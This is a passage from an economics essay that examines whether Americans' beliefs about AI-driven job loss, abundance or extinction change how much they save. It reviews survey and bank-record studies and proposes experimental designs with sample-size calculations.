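None of these studies covers growth near 30 percent a year. The largest oil discovery was worth an estimated 63 times the country's GDP, but the estimates don't show how saving responds to so much wealth, because they assume that the response is proportional to the size of the discovery. On that assumption, the largest discovery would have lowered saving by more than 70 percent of GDP. The true response must level off at some unknown point.

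People who ignore small changes in their prospects may still react to large ones, because the cost of ignoring them rises much faster than the change itself. Suppose the two-period household, which can't borrow, goes on saving 30 whatever it expects. The table shows how much worse off this makes it, as a share of its consumption in both periods:

| What the household expects later | Best saving | Cost of still saving 30 |
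|---|---|---|
| An income of 40.4 | 29.8 | Less than 0.001% |
| A 10% chance of 200, otherwise 40 | 27.4 | 0.06% |
| A 50% chance of 200, otherwise 40 | 13.9 | 2% |
| An income of 200 for certain | 0 | 10% |

The experiments changed beliefs by amounts closer to the first row, where a sensible person might not bother to adjust their saving. Their results therefore don't show that someone convinced AI will make them rich would keep saving as before. But a person who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of AI making them rich would gain almost nothing by adjusting, and may well behave like the bank's customers, who changed their forecasts but not their spending.

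## Surveys of AI expectations and saving

Americans are much more likely to expect AI to take jobs than to make people rich. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70 percent thought AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger 2026) summarises a February poll in which 17 percent expected AI to be good for the US economy and 45 percent expected it to be bad. If people act on these beliefs, fear of losing jobs should affect saving more than hope of abundance.

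### How many workers fear for their own jobs?

Expecting other people to lose their jobs gives a household little reason to save. At the end of 2025, 60 percent of the workers surveyed for the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. Only about 10 percent were worried about their own jobs, up from 5 percent a year earlier. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65 percent expected their industry to lose workers, but only 3 percent were worried about their own jobs.

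Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20 percent. It was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among everyone else.

These averages don't describe a typical worker. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53 percent put the chance below 5 percent. Among those who did, 40 percent put it below 5 percent, but one in ten put it above 50 percent. A fairly small number of very worried people can therefore raise the average to 20 percent, which helps reconcile this survey with the Boston Fed's.

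The average also looks high beside workers' other expectations. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next 12 months at 13 percent. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 24 percent over two years, so AI alone would account for most of it. Hartley and colleagues found no clear sign of AI job losses in the labour market. Job postings fell by 2.7 percent more where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gap larger than about 8 percent. Their postings data end in February 2025 and their layoff data in November 2025. A different measure of exposure, based on how people actually use AI, did show a significant fall in postings.

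The fear can affect saving whether or not it is justified, but how much depends on what workers think will happen after they lose the job. *The importance of job loss risk for individual savings* (Juelsrud and Wold, 2022) uses Norwegian tax data and finds that the pay and benefits of people who became unemployed fell by an average of 36 percent that year. Someone who expects a loss of that size needs a reserve of a few months' pay, while someone who expects AI to make their work permanently worthless needs enough to live on for decades, like the two-period household that loses all its later income. Answers to Hartley and colleagues' question don't show which of these losses a worker expects.

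Fear of displacement may spread as more people use AI. Among people in the same broad occupation, those who used AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 percentage points higher. Only 23 percent of Americans use AI regularly, according to YouGov (2026). The type of use also seems to matter. Nearly half of the less worried users had AI help them write, compared with a third of the more worried users, who were more likely to use it for programming or mathematics.

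### Extinction, abundance and dates

Pollsters ask about extinction less often. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

If those 27 percent acted on their answer, saving would fall substantially. A 50 percent chance of extinction cuts the two-period household's saving from 30 to 6.7. If 27 percent of households held that belief and the rest saw no risk, average saving would fall by about a fifth. But the voters didn't give a date, and someone who expects extinction in 200 years has no reason to stop paying into a pension. Many may also hold the belief too loosely to act on it, as most people seem to have done with nuclear war.

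Other polls use vaguer wording. In one, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, but they could have been thinking of nuclear weapons. An earlier YouGov poll asked about AI. Between March 2025 and later that year, more people were concerned that AI would end the human race, while fewer believed it would reduce jobs in their industry. In theory, both changes should lower saving. But the Boston Fed found that worry about one's own job doubled over roughly the same period, so whether job worries rose or fell depends on the question.

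The polls show little sign that people expect the kind of abundance Musk predicts. The closest question was about AI's effect on the economy, and even among people under 30, only 22 percent expected that effect to be positive. A person could also expect a positive effect without expecting to become rich, let alone so rich that savings would be pointless.

Polls on timelines are also rare. Our World in Data found few surveys that had repeated the same question about AI for years. One of them, from YouGov, asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence but not when, so the answers can't be used to work out how much someone should save before then.

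UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang had adults read about the rapid development of AI models. Readers expected automation somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook hardly changed. People who expect AI sooner may therefore not change how much they save unless they also connect it with their own finances.

### Worried workers who expect to save less

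Only one of these surveys also asked Americans about saving, and its result is the opposite of what precautionary saving would predict. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses the Boston Fed's questions in a New York Fed survey from December 2024 and December 2025. The proportion of workers who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings the following year rose from 11 to 21 percent. In both years, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were more likely than other workers to expect this.

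Chapleau and colleagues then controlled for age, sex, race, education, marital status, income, industry, occupation, state, use of AI at work and the year of the survey. They also controlled for whether the worker had already saved less that year, so that people in temporary hardship would not distort the result. Worried workers were still about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less.

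The estimate is imprecise because only 116 of the 1,356 workers were worried about losing their job to AI, according to an appendix from the Boston Fed. If about a quarter of those 116 expected to save less, chance could move that share by 8 points in either direction. The true difference could plausibly be close to zero or twice the estimate.

Worry about AI also can't explain much of the rise from 11 to 21 percent in the share of workers who expected to save less. The share who were worried rose by about 5 points, and worried workers were 8 points more likely than others to expect to save less, so the increase in worry adds only about 0.4 points. Most of the change happened among workers who weren't worried, who were 10 points more likely to expect to save less in 2025 than in 2024.

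Worried workers' expectations, by contrast, hardly changed. In both years, these workers were about 15 points more likely to expect to save less than unworried workers were in 2024. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from about 15 points to 5, while the number of worried workers doubled. The narrowing could be due to chance, since the 2024 survey probably included only a few dozen worried workers. It could also have happened because the first people to worry about AI were unusual in some way that the controls missed, such as being generally pessimistic.

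Prices explain more of the rise. In 2025, about 41 percent of workers said they couldn't have afforded the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35 percent expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of the others and 11 percent of all workers in 2024. When Chapleau and colleagues included affordability in their analysis of the 2025 answers, its effect was about twice that of worry about AI, and the effect of worry became slightly smaller and less certain.

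The two problems also seem to add up. Compared with workers who had neither problem, those who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. The difference was nearly twice as large for workers with both.

The relation between worry and saving was strongest among older workers and men. Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than younger, unworried workers to expect to save less, though only about 44 of the worried workers were over 45. In the theory, people near retirement have the strongest reason to save against displacement, because they have the least time to recover. Worried men were also more likely than unworried women to expect to save less, but worried women were not.

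Saving expectations also varied with experience of AI. Among worried workers over 45, those who had used AI at work were much less likely to expect to save less than those who hadn't. Among younger worried workers, those who had used it were more likely to expect to save less. Chapleau and colleagues advise caution because some of these groups are very small, and older workers who use AI may simply be better off.

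### Job-loss fears and actual saving

Studies that measure what people actually save mostly find that people save more when they fear losing their jobs. Juelsrud and Wold's study is the most convincing because it uses a sudden event, the 2014 collapse in the international oil price, that made some workers' jobs riskier than others'. Norwegian engineers had about a 1 percent chance of losing their job each year before the collapse, and that risk then rose sixfold. Other highly skilled workers in the same two counties faced the same local recession but a much smaller increase in risk.

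The engineers' bank deposits grew by about $1,300 a year relative to the other workers', or just under 4 percent. Juelsrud and Wold calculate that each extra percentage point of job-loss risk raised deposits by 1.4 to 1.7 percent. The increase came from engineers who had joined their employer recently and so were the most likely to be laid off. To separate the fear of job loss from its consequences, Juelsrud and Wold counted only people who still had jobs and, in a separate test, looked only at saving before unemployment had risen.

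They had no record of what the engineers believed. *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance* (Hartmann and Leth-Petersen, 2023) uses a survey that did record people's beliefs. Each year from 2010 to 2016, interviewers phoned thousands of Danes and asked how likely they were to spend some time without a job in the coming year. The researchers then linked the answers to tax records of bank deposits to see whether people saved more when they became more worried.

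When the expected chance of unemployment rose by 10 percentage points among Danes with at least two months' income in the bank, their deposits rose by about 0.57 percent of a year's income. (The paper's text gives 0.06, but according to its table that is roughly the effect of a one-point rise.) People with less in the bank, who made up about 44 percent of the observations, showed no clear response.

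The Danish effect is much smaller than the Norwegian one. For someone with $10,000 in the bank, a 10-point increase in risk would mean about $1,400 to $1,700 more on the Norwegian estimate but only about $70 on the Danish one. (The Danes in question held about 80 percent of a year's income in the bank, so 0.57 percent of income is about 0.7 percent of their deposits.)

Part of the difference is that the Danes overestimated their risk. On average they expected a 17 percent chance of unemployment, and about 6 percent became unemployed. A person whose answer was 10 points higher was only about 3 points more likely to lose work. Their answers were also erratic, with a few people going from 0 to 100 or back in a year. This probably makes the estimated effect too small. The 20 percent chance that Americans give of losing their job to AI may well be too high also, so it would be a mistake to multiply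 it by the Norwegian estimate.

According to the University of Copenhagen's *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (2025), a later study by Hartmann found that Danish workers see their own jobs as less secure and behave more cautiously when colleagues, relatives or former classmates lose theirs. If AI starts to cause visible layoffs, many people who keep their jobs could also change how much they save.

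### Pension contributions in Luxembourg

*Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, is the only one of these studies to connect fear of AI with actual saving. It surveyed workers in Luxembourg about the risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their jobs or tasks. Workers who saw a greater risk contributed more to voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from groups that typically have less stable jobs.

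Lee and colleagues argue that the fear causes the saving. They use instrumental variables, a method which isolates the part of people's fear that an outside factor predicts. The method works if that factor affects pension contributions only through fear, which is hard to guarantee when the subject is technology and work. Workers' perceptions of the risk differed by education, skill level and sector, all of which also affect how much they can put into a pension.

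A report for the European Commission (2024), which apparently used the same survey, concludes more cautiously that workers who think technology threatens their jobs may be more willing to pay into a voluntary pension, and that this pattern varies by sex and age group. In wider European data, the report found that people with more routine jobs contributed less because they earned less. So workers whose jobs are easiest to automate may save little, even if fear makes them save more than they otherwise would.

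A pension is an odd place to keep money for a period of unemployment, since people usually can't withdraw it until they retire. Juelsrud and Wold's theoretical model suggests an explanation. In it, households choose between bank deposits, which they can use at any time, and an investment that pays more but is locked up until the last period. A higher risk of temporary unemployment leads them to hold more deposits, whereas lower income in the last period leads them to move money from deposits to the locked-up investment, because they won't need it until then and can earn the higher return.

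This fits both countries. Norwegian engineers faced a higher risk of job loss and added to their bank accounts but not to their other investments. Workers in Luxembourg may have been more concerned that technology would reduce their earnings for the rest of their careers. If so, a study of bank accounts alone would miss much of the response to transformative AI, and might even find that bank savings fell.

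### Why would worried Americans expect to save less?

The simplest explanation is that they expect to lose their jobs soon. People save before they lose a job and draw on their savings afterwards. *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, by Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, found that households in Denmark made up for half of the income lost in the first two years after a job loss by saving less in liquid assets, and for only 30 percent by spending less. A worker who expects to be laid off next year should therefore expect to save less next year.

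The Boston Fed's question makes this especially likely to show up, because it compares next year with this year. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year, wants to consume the same amount in each of the next three years and expects to lose half a year's pay at some point. With no interest, the worker's saving would be:

| Expected loss of half a year's pay | Saving this year | Saving next year | Expects to save a lower share next year? |
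|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Next year | 16.7 | −33.3 | Yes |
| The year after next | 16.7 | 16.7 | No |

Both worried workers save more this year than the one who isn't worried. But the worker who expects to lose their job early would count as evidence against precautionary saving, and the worker who expects to lose it later would not count as evidence for it. The survey took place in December, so "next year" was only a few weeks away. A worker who thinks AI will take their job in 2035 has little reason to expect their saving to fall in 2026.

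The question also records only whether people expect to save less. Suppose a quarter of worried workers expect to cut their saving rate by 2 points, another quarter expect to raise it by 4, and the rest expect no change. The group expects to save more on average, but in the Boston Fed's analysis it would still look as if it planned to save less than a group in which nobody expected any change.

Lack of spare income is a less complete explanation. The Danish results suggest that people with little money in the bank can't respond to a greater risk of unemployment. That would explain a lack of any effect from worry, but not why worry made people expect to save less. Lack of spare income would explain that only if the worried people were also short of money for another reason, such as higher prices or a struggling employer. Chapleau and colleagues think financial distress may be part of the explanation,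 and the controls for income and affordability can only partly remove its influence.

Some workers may also plan to invest their money instead of putting it in the bank. Chapleau and colleagues define the saving rate as the share of income that workers plan to save "rather than invest or spend". By that definition, someone who stops adding to a bank account and buys shares in AI companies as protection against displacement is saving less, although economists would say their saving hadn't changed. But the statement put to workers didn't mention investing, so it isn't clear how many of them made the distinction.

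This error could make precautionary saving look either too small or too large. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019) found that workers who thought they were more likely to lose their jobs saved more but held less of their money in risky assets. If Americans who fear AI do the same, money they move from shares into the bank would look like extra saving. Which error is larger depends on whether workers see AI shares as insurance or as another risk, and researchers could easily ask them in a survey.

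Finally, people who expect to save less don't always do so. The Malaysian bank customers' spending plans were only weakly related to what they spent later. The evidence on actual behaviour from Norway and Denmark is stronger, but it concerns ordinary unemployment. On balance, fear of losing a job to AI probably raises saving among people who can afford to save and don't expect the loss immediately. The Boston Fed's result is weak evidence against that, because workers who were saving as a precaution could have given the same answers.

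### AI and saving in China

Job insecurity rose on a much larger scale in China in the late 1990s, when the government reformed state-owned enterprises and made many workers' incomes far less certain. VoxChina's *Evidence of Precautionary Savings in China* estimates that precautionary saving accounted for about 40 percent of the wealth these workers' households accumulated between 1995 and 2002. Displacement by transformative AI might resemble the Chinese case more than it resembles the ordinary risk of unemployment in Denmark.

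*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?* looks for an effect of AI itself, using data on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020. It starts from the idea that people who fear becoming redundant will save more. The estimates control for permanent differences between cities and for events that affected the whole country in a given year. They show an inverted U, in which saving first rises as a city's AI develops and then falls. If saving depends on AI development, A, as

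S = a + bA − cA²,

with b and c both positive, it peaks when A = b/(2c). In China's largest, "first-tier" cities, the peak came at a lower level of AI.

One reading is that people save while they fear displacement and run down their savings once it happens. But city averages can't show whether the people who feared AI were the ones who saved more. Cities with more AI also tend to have richer residents, more expensive housing and easier access to credit. These can change over time, so controlling for fixed differences between cities doesn't fully account for them. The study also finds an inverted U between saving and the growth of the digital economy, which AI promotes. Online shopping and borrowing could reduce saving even if nobody was thinking about their job. The data also stop before ChatGPT, so they are of little use for judging how people respond to the AI systems they now expect to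 replace them.

*How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* examines what happened after industrial robots arrived in China. Workers who were more exposed to robots lost wages and jobs, but there was no sign that they saved or consumed less. They borrowed about 10 percent more, took more technical training and were more likely to retire early. They also invested about 24 percent more in their children's after-school activities. National accounts would count most of that as consumption, but a parent who pays for tutoring because they lost their job to robots is providing for the future much as a saver does. Surveys about AI that cover only financial savings would also miss this response.

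### What people who expect AI soon say they do

There is only anecdotal evidence about people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Soares is the best-known example of someone who has stopped adding to a retirement account. *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, November 2026) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect such AI soon, whether they had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on their "bucket list". Two people replied in the first few hours, and neither had stopped saving.

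One of them thought that if AI was going to create a permanent underclass, people who saw this coming should try to avoid falling into it, so the prospect was no reason to save less. The other was "trying to be more careful with money" to get through a strange period, and argued that even someone who saw an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years should plan for the other 20 percent.

Two replies are too few to show what most people with these beliefs do, and anyone who had spent their savings might not want to admit it. But the second reply makes more economic sense than it may seem to. If the two-period household thinks there is an 80 percent chance of extinction and expects its usual income of 40 if it survives, it wants to borrow 16.7. If it expects AI to leave it with no income if it survives, it saves 16.7 instead.

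## How to test whether AI expectations change saving

Americans saved 3.8 percent of their after-tax income in September 2026, down from 5.1 percent a year earlier (Mark 2026, *Americans are saving just 3.8% of their income*). People could be spending more because they expect AI to bring abundance or extinction, but the fall also has several simpler explanations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what individual people believe and what they do with their money.

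### Why the national saving rate can't settle it

Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer (2019), in *Dissecting Saving Dynamics*, explained about 90 percent of the variation in the American personal saving rate between 1966 and 2011 with three variables: household wealth, how easily people could borrow, and how much unemployment they expected. In their model, households that might lose their jobs aim for a target ratio of wealth to income. They save more when they are below the target and spend more when they are above it. Fear of unemployment raises the target, while easy credit lowers it because people who can borrow need a smaller reserve.

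In an earlier version of the paper, Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer (2012) also tried income inequality, tax rates, pensions and the age of the population, and found that these added little. Across the two versions, the main estimates are:

| Change | Effect on the saving rate |
|---|---|
| Household wealth falls by one year's disposable income | Up 1.5 points |
| Expected unemployment rate rises by 1 point | Up 0.2 to 0.6 points |
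| Borrowing becomes easier, as it did from 1966 to 2007 | Down about 6 points |

Rising wealth alone could explain a good part of the 1.3-point fall in the saving rate over the year. American households became $12.8 trillion richer in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because share prices rose. Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, quote an economist who attributes this to the AI boom. The gain equalled about half a year's national disposable income, so it would lower the saving rate by about 0.8 points on Carroll and colleagues' estimate. Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research that people spend about a penny of each extra dollar of stock market wealth, which implies a fall of 0.5 points.

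Both figures are rough, because households have never been this rich relative to their incomes. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*, puts their wealth at $195.9 trillion, about eight times disposable income. The ratio stayed below about 6.5 between 1966 and 2011.

Peck and Phillips also report that the share of people taking more out of investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019, in data from more than 20 million JPMorgan Chase accounts. People who expected doom or abundance would do this, but so would people who wanted to enjoy their gains or needed to sell shares to pay for groceries.

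Job worries push the other way. In October, Americans put the chance that unemployment would be higher in a year at 45.3 percent on average, the highest since April 2020 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020*, 2026). Yet unemployment was historically low and hiring was picking up (Irwin and Brown, *Low unemployment, but job worries persist*, 2026). People also saw a greater risk of losing their own job but a better chance of finding another (Derby, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, 2026). A researcher would get different results depending on which of these measures they used for job risk.

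Inflation also distorts the saving rate because the official figures count all interest as income, the problem Hendershott and Peek corrected for. According to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), prices rose 3.8 percent in a year, so most of the interest on an account that paid 4 percent only offset inflation. Higher prices also leave people with less to save. In September, disposable income fell by 0.2 percent after inflation, while spending rose by 0.1 percent.

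The published saving rate is also revised. In October the rate was 4.1 percent, with disposable income up $200.5 billion and outlays up $69.3 billion. These figures imply a September rate of about 3.6 percent, not 3.8. Later revisions can be much larger. Carroll and colleagues say revisions of 3 to 5 percent of disposable income are not uncommon, and their 2019 paper excludes data after 2011 partly for this reason. A revision of that size could erase the whole decline since 2025.

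All this could easily hide an effect of beliefs about AI. If 5 percent of households, with average incomes, each cut their saving rate by 10 percentage points, the national rate would fall by half a point, about as much as it rose in October alone.

Controlling for wealth and expected unemployment, then attributing the remaining differences in saving to AI, would remove much of the effect being tested. Fear of displacement should affect saving because people expect to lose work, and hopes for AI have helped to raise share prices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own estimates, which treat wealth, credit and fear of unemployment as independent causes, though fear may itself lower share prices and make banks less willing to lend.

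### Following beliefs and bank accounts together

Researchers could ask the same people every few months what they expect from AI and, with their permission, link the answers to their bank, pension, investment and loan records. Each person would give the probability of four outcomes over the next 20 years, adding up to 100 percent: AI kills everyone, AI makes them much richer, AI takes over their work and leaves them poorer, or none of these. They would also say when they expect any of the first three to happen.

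The researchers would then estimate

Δs = a + b_E Δp_E + b_R Δp_R + b_D Δp_D + error,

where Δs is the change in a person's saving rate and the Δp terms are changes in the probabilities they give to extinction, riches and displacement. In the two-period example, a 10 percent chance of each changed saving by −3.7, −2.6 and +3.9 points. That suggests values of roughly −0.4, −0.3 and +0.4 for the three b's. A single question about how worried people are would mix these beliefs together and might find no effect, because they can cancel out.

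As in Russett and Slemrod's surveys, looking at changes in each person's beliefs and saving removes lasting differences between people, but not the effects of events that change both. A programmer whose employer announces layoffs may become more afraid of AI and start saving in the same week, but might have saved just as much if the layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Asking people about their risk of losing their job for reasons other than AI would only partly solve this.

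Careless answers are also a problem, as the Danish unemployment survey showed. If half the variation in how people's answers change is noise, the estimated effect will be about half the true one. Researchers could ask each question twice, a week apart and in different words, and use one answer to predict the other. This corrects the estimate as long as people don't make the same mistake both times.

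A person who reads that AI is improving quickly may also raise all three probabilities at once. Researchers would then struggle to tell which belief changed that person's saving. If two of the beliefs had a correlation of 0.8, researchers would need about 2.8 times as many people to estimate each belief's effect as precisely as they could if the two were uncorrelated.

The timing of the interviews also matters. In Carroll and colleagues' model, saving jumps when people come to believe their risk of unemployment is permanently higher, then gradually falls to a level still above the old one, because households first have to build up a larger reserve and then only have to maintain it. A researcher who interviewed households two years after they became worried might find a small effect on the saving rate, even if the households had put aside a lot of money in between, so it would be sensible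 to measure wealth as well as saving.

The records need to cover all of a person's accounts, because a transfer to a brokerage looks like spending if researchers see only a current account. People who agree to share all their records may be unusually trusting or organized with money, so their response may not be typical. Countries like Denmark, where researchers have already linked survey answers to tax records, would be a good place to start.

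### Giving people a forecast at random

In an information experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a forecast about AI, so other influences on saving, such as layoffs among programmers, do not bias the comparison. However, it is hard to get people to change their expectations.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024 for *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They told some workers that a well-known study estimated generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and told others 47 percent. Both numbers came from real research on how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, which is not quite the same as how many could be replaced. Workers gave their own forecasts of job replacement 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, both before and after they were told the number.

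About 46 percent of the Americans and 59 percent of the Japanese didn't change their ten-year forecast. For each percentage point between the study's figure and their own, Americans moved their forecasts by 0.07 points on average and Japanese workers by 0.11. The study's two figures were 33 points apart, but the two groups of Americans ended up with forecasts only about 2.3 points apart.

People who were confident in their original answer changed it least. Americans who weren't confident changed their ten-year forecast by 0.15 points for each point of difference, while confident Americans changed theirs by about 0.05. Researchers running an experiment on saving might therefore learn more from people who haven't made up their minds about AI.

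Such small changes in belief make it hard to estimate their effects. A common rule of thumb is that the F statistic, which measures how strongly the random forecast predicts people's beliefs, should be at least 10. Aoki and colleagues report values between 5.5 and 9.5, so their estimates of the effects are uncertain. Americans who came to expect more job replacement in the next year also expected less demand for their own kind of work, but were no more willing to learn about AI or use it. In Japan, a one-point increase in expected job replacement over the same period made workers about 5 percentage points more likely to want to use AI at work.

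Aoki and colleagues didn't study saving. They asked workers about jobs in society generally and told them not to answer about their own, so a study of saving would need to change the question. They also dropped people who answered 0 or 100 percent, about 500 in each Japanese group and 200 in each American one. This made little difference to their results, but a study of saving should include these people because their certainty makes them especially interesting.

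The Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement also came to expect higher inflation. Expected inflation can itself affect saving, so if they had then saved less, it would have been hard to tell which belief was responsible. Almost any forecast about AI could change other expectations in this way. The best researchers can do is ask about those expectations too, and use several forecasts that change the various expectations in different proportions.

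Giving people a date for AI's arrival didn't work much better. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth got no date. According to UC Merced, only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing work to automation. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the earlier dates. But people who read the earlier dates weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read the 2060 date, so the differences between dates could be chance.

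People may find near dates more credible now than in early 2024, but the experiment gives reason not to assume that a more dramatic forecast will change beliefs more. It also measured attitudes only once, so it couldn't show whether the extra worry lasted long enough to affect saving.

*AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, asks people to imagine a risk instead of giving them a forecast. The plan is for 645 American workers to imagine a 50 percent chance of losing some of their tasks within a year, which would cut their earnings by 40 percent with no set end date. Half will imagine losing the tasks to an AI system and half to another person. The main outcome is how satisfied they are with their finances, on a scale from 0 to 10.

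In the Euler equation, it makes no difference who or what takes the work. If the two-period household faced a 50 percent chance of losing 40 percent of its later income, it would save about 34.5 instead of 30 either way. If satisfaction differed between You's groups, that would suggest people think the AI risk involves more than the lost income, perhaps because AI would also take the other jobs they might apply for. That would be useful to know because the best evidence on job fears and saving comes from ordinary unemployment and might not apply to AI. But You doesn't plan to measure saving, and people may not know how they would feel about a risk they are only imagining.

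A better experiment for our purpose would give different groups true forecasts about their own occupation, economic growth, or extinction. Another group would read about a use of AI unrelated to their finances, so that all the groups would be thinking about AI. Researchers would ask about beliefs again after three months and follow people's accounts for at least a year.

Researchers could test whether fear of extinction reduces saving by finding people who already think extinction is very likely and showing some of them a credible lower estimate. If fear does reduce saving, the people shown the lower estimate should save more. This would be kinder than frightening people about extinction to see whether they spend their pensions, and just as informative. Frightening them for that purpose would be hard to justify.

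### How many people an experiment needs

People's saving rates vary enormously from one person to the next and from year to year, which makes small effects hard to see. If the standard deviation of saving rates is σ and researchers want to detect a difference of d between two equally large groups, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / d²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ at 20 percentage points:

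| Difference in saving rates | People per group |
|---|---|
| 4.4 points | 320 |
| 2 points | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 6,270 |
| 0.5 points | 25,090 |

If You's trial had measured saving, it could have detected a difference of about 4.4 points. Aoki and colleagues had about 1,200 Americans in each group, enough to detect 2.3 points, and Menon and Zhang had roughly 610 people in each, enough to detect 3.2. None of the three experiments was large enough to detect a one-point change in saving, even if the researchers had measured it.

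We could expect a forecast like Aoki and colleagues' to change saving by about one point at most. If a worker who had seen no risk to their own job raised their estimate of that risk by 2.3 points, as much as Americans' views about jobs in general changed, the two-period household would save about 1 point more. If people's views of their own jobs changed only half as much, the effect would be about half a point, and the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it.

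Researchers can use smaller groups if they know what people saved beforehand. If saving in one year has a correlation of 0.7 with saving in the next, controlling for the earlier year cuts the number of people needed roughly in half, to about 3,200 per group. Some people would refuse to share their account records. If one in five agreed, researchers would have to ask about 31,000 people for every 6,270 they needed. It may be easier to work with a bank that already has the records, as the researchers in Malaysia did, although one bank's records won't show all of people's saving.

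Comparisons between kinds of people need the largest samples. To find out whether parents respond differently from people without children, researchers have to estimate the effect on each and subtract one from the other. If half the sample are parents, detecting a one-point difference between the effects takes about 25,000 people in each experimental group.

### Sudden changes in attention

News sometimes changes beliefs more than any paragraph in a survey could. In September 2026, for example, public attention to AI risk surged. An event study would compare people's saving before and after the surge.

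The national saving rate fell in September and rose again in October. Changes in income and spending were enough to produce this pattern without anyone having thought about AI, though it could easily be mistaken for people briefly stopping saving out of fear. In September, disposable income grew by 0.3 percent, while consumer spending grew by 0.6 percent, partly because prices rose quickly. In October, income grew by 0.8 percent and spending by 0.3 percent. Around the end of September, the ten-year government bond yield also rose above 5.3 percent, and energy prices were rising because of the war in Iran.

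A comparison between people would remove whatever affected everyone equally. Researchers could find out beforehand who follows news about AI and then estimate

s_it = a_i + m_t + b(F_i × A_t) + error,

where s_it is person i's saving in week t. The a_i allow for lasting differences between people and the m_t for whatever happened to everyone that week. F_i is 1 for people who follow AI news, and A_t is 1 after the event. If the followers' saving rate fell from 10 to 8.5 percent while other people's fell from 6 to 5, the estimate of b would be −0.5 points.

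Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't works only if the two groups' saving would otherwise have changed in the same way. People who follow AI news probably own more technology shares and are more likely to work in software, so a fall in share prices or a round of layoffs would affect them more. Researchers should check whether the groups' saving moved together in earlier months, and whether the same comparison finds similar "effects" on dates without major AI news.

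People may follow an AI story without believing it. Someone may read about extinction for a week and come away thinking it less likely. To measure how the news changed beliefs, researchers would need a survey that was already under way when it broke. If a firm interviews a few hundred randomly chosen people every day, those it reaches just after the news should resemble those it reached just before, except for what they have heard. The New York Fed's October survey wouldn't be enough, because although the average chance that people gave to higher unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points from September, the question wasn't about AI.

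If something else happened to AI enthusiasts in September 2026, even a sample of a million bank accounts wouldn't reveal it, because the study would still cover only one episode. Slemrod had the same difficulty with the Doomsday Clock, which moved only eight times in his study, and Andrews and Farboodi had it with 30 model releases. Researchers would have to repeat the study over many episodes, preferably including some that made AI seem less dangerous or further away.

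Card spending can change within days, but most people set their pension contributions once and forget about them. Researchers using pension data would therefore need to track decisions, such as someone logging in to lower their contribution, rather than the amount that goes in each month.

### Paying people to choose between now and later

Choices with real money show whether people mean what they say, as they did in the experiment with Camping's followers. But the date those followers believed in was only days away, while most people who worry about AI are thinking about events years away.

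If someone sees a 2 percent chance each year that money will become useless, the $7 that the median Adventist wanted for waiting four weeks rises only to about $7.01, a difference too small to notice. For a ten-year wait, the same belief raises the amount required by 22 percent.

So the delays have to be long, which means inflation and distrust can also affect the choice. Inflation of 3.8 percent a year would cut a payment's value by 31 percent in ten years, so researchers should promise to adjust payments for inflation. Participants also have to trust that the university will pay them in 2036. To reassure them, the researchers could put the money into a government bond in the participant's name. They could also compare people's choices when the wait is five years and when it is ten, since people who simply distrust researchers should dislike both.

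People's answers can also reflect the interest rates available to them rather than their beliefs about AI. If $100 invested safely earns 3 percent above inflation, it becomes $134 in today's money in ten years, so nobody should accept less than $134 then in place of $100 now, whatever they think about AI. Someone who can borrow at 8 percent above inflation should accept anything over $216, because they could borrow $100 now, repay the loan out of the later payment, and keep the difference. This holds even for someone who expects extinction, since they get to spend the $100 either way. Only answers between $134 and $216 would then reveal much about beliefs. Many people won't think this through, but the ones who do are probably overrepresented among those with strong opinions about AI.

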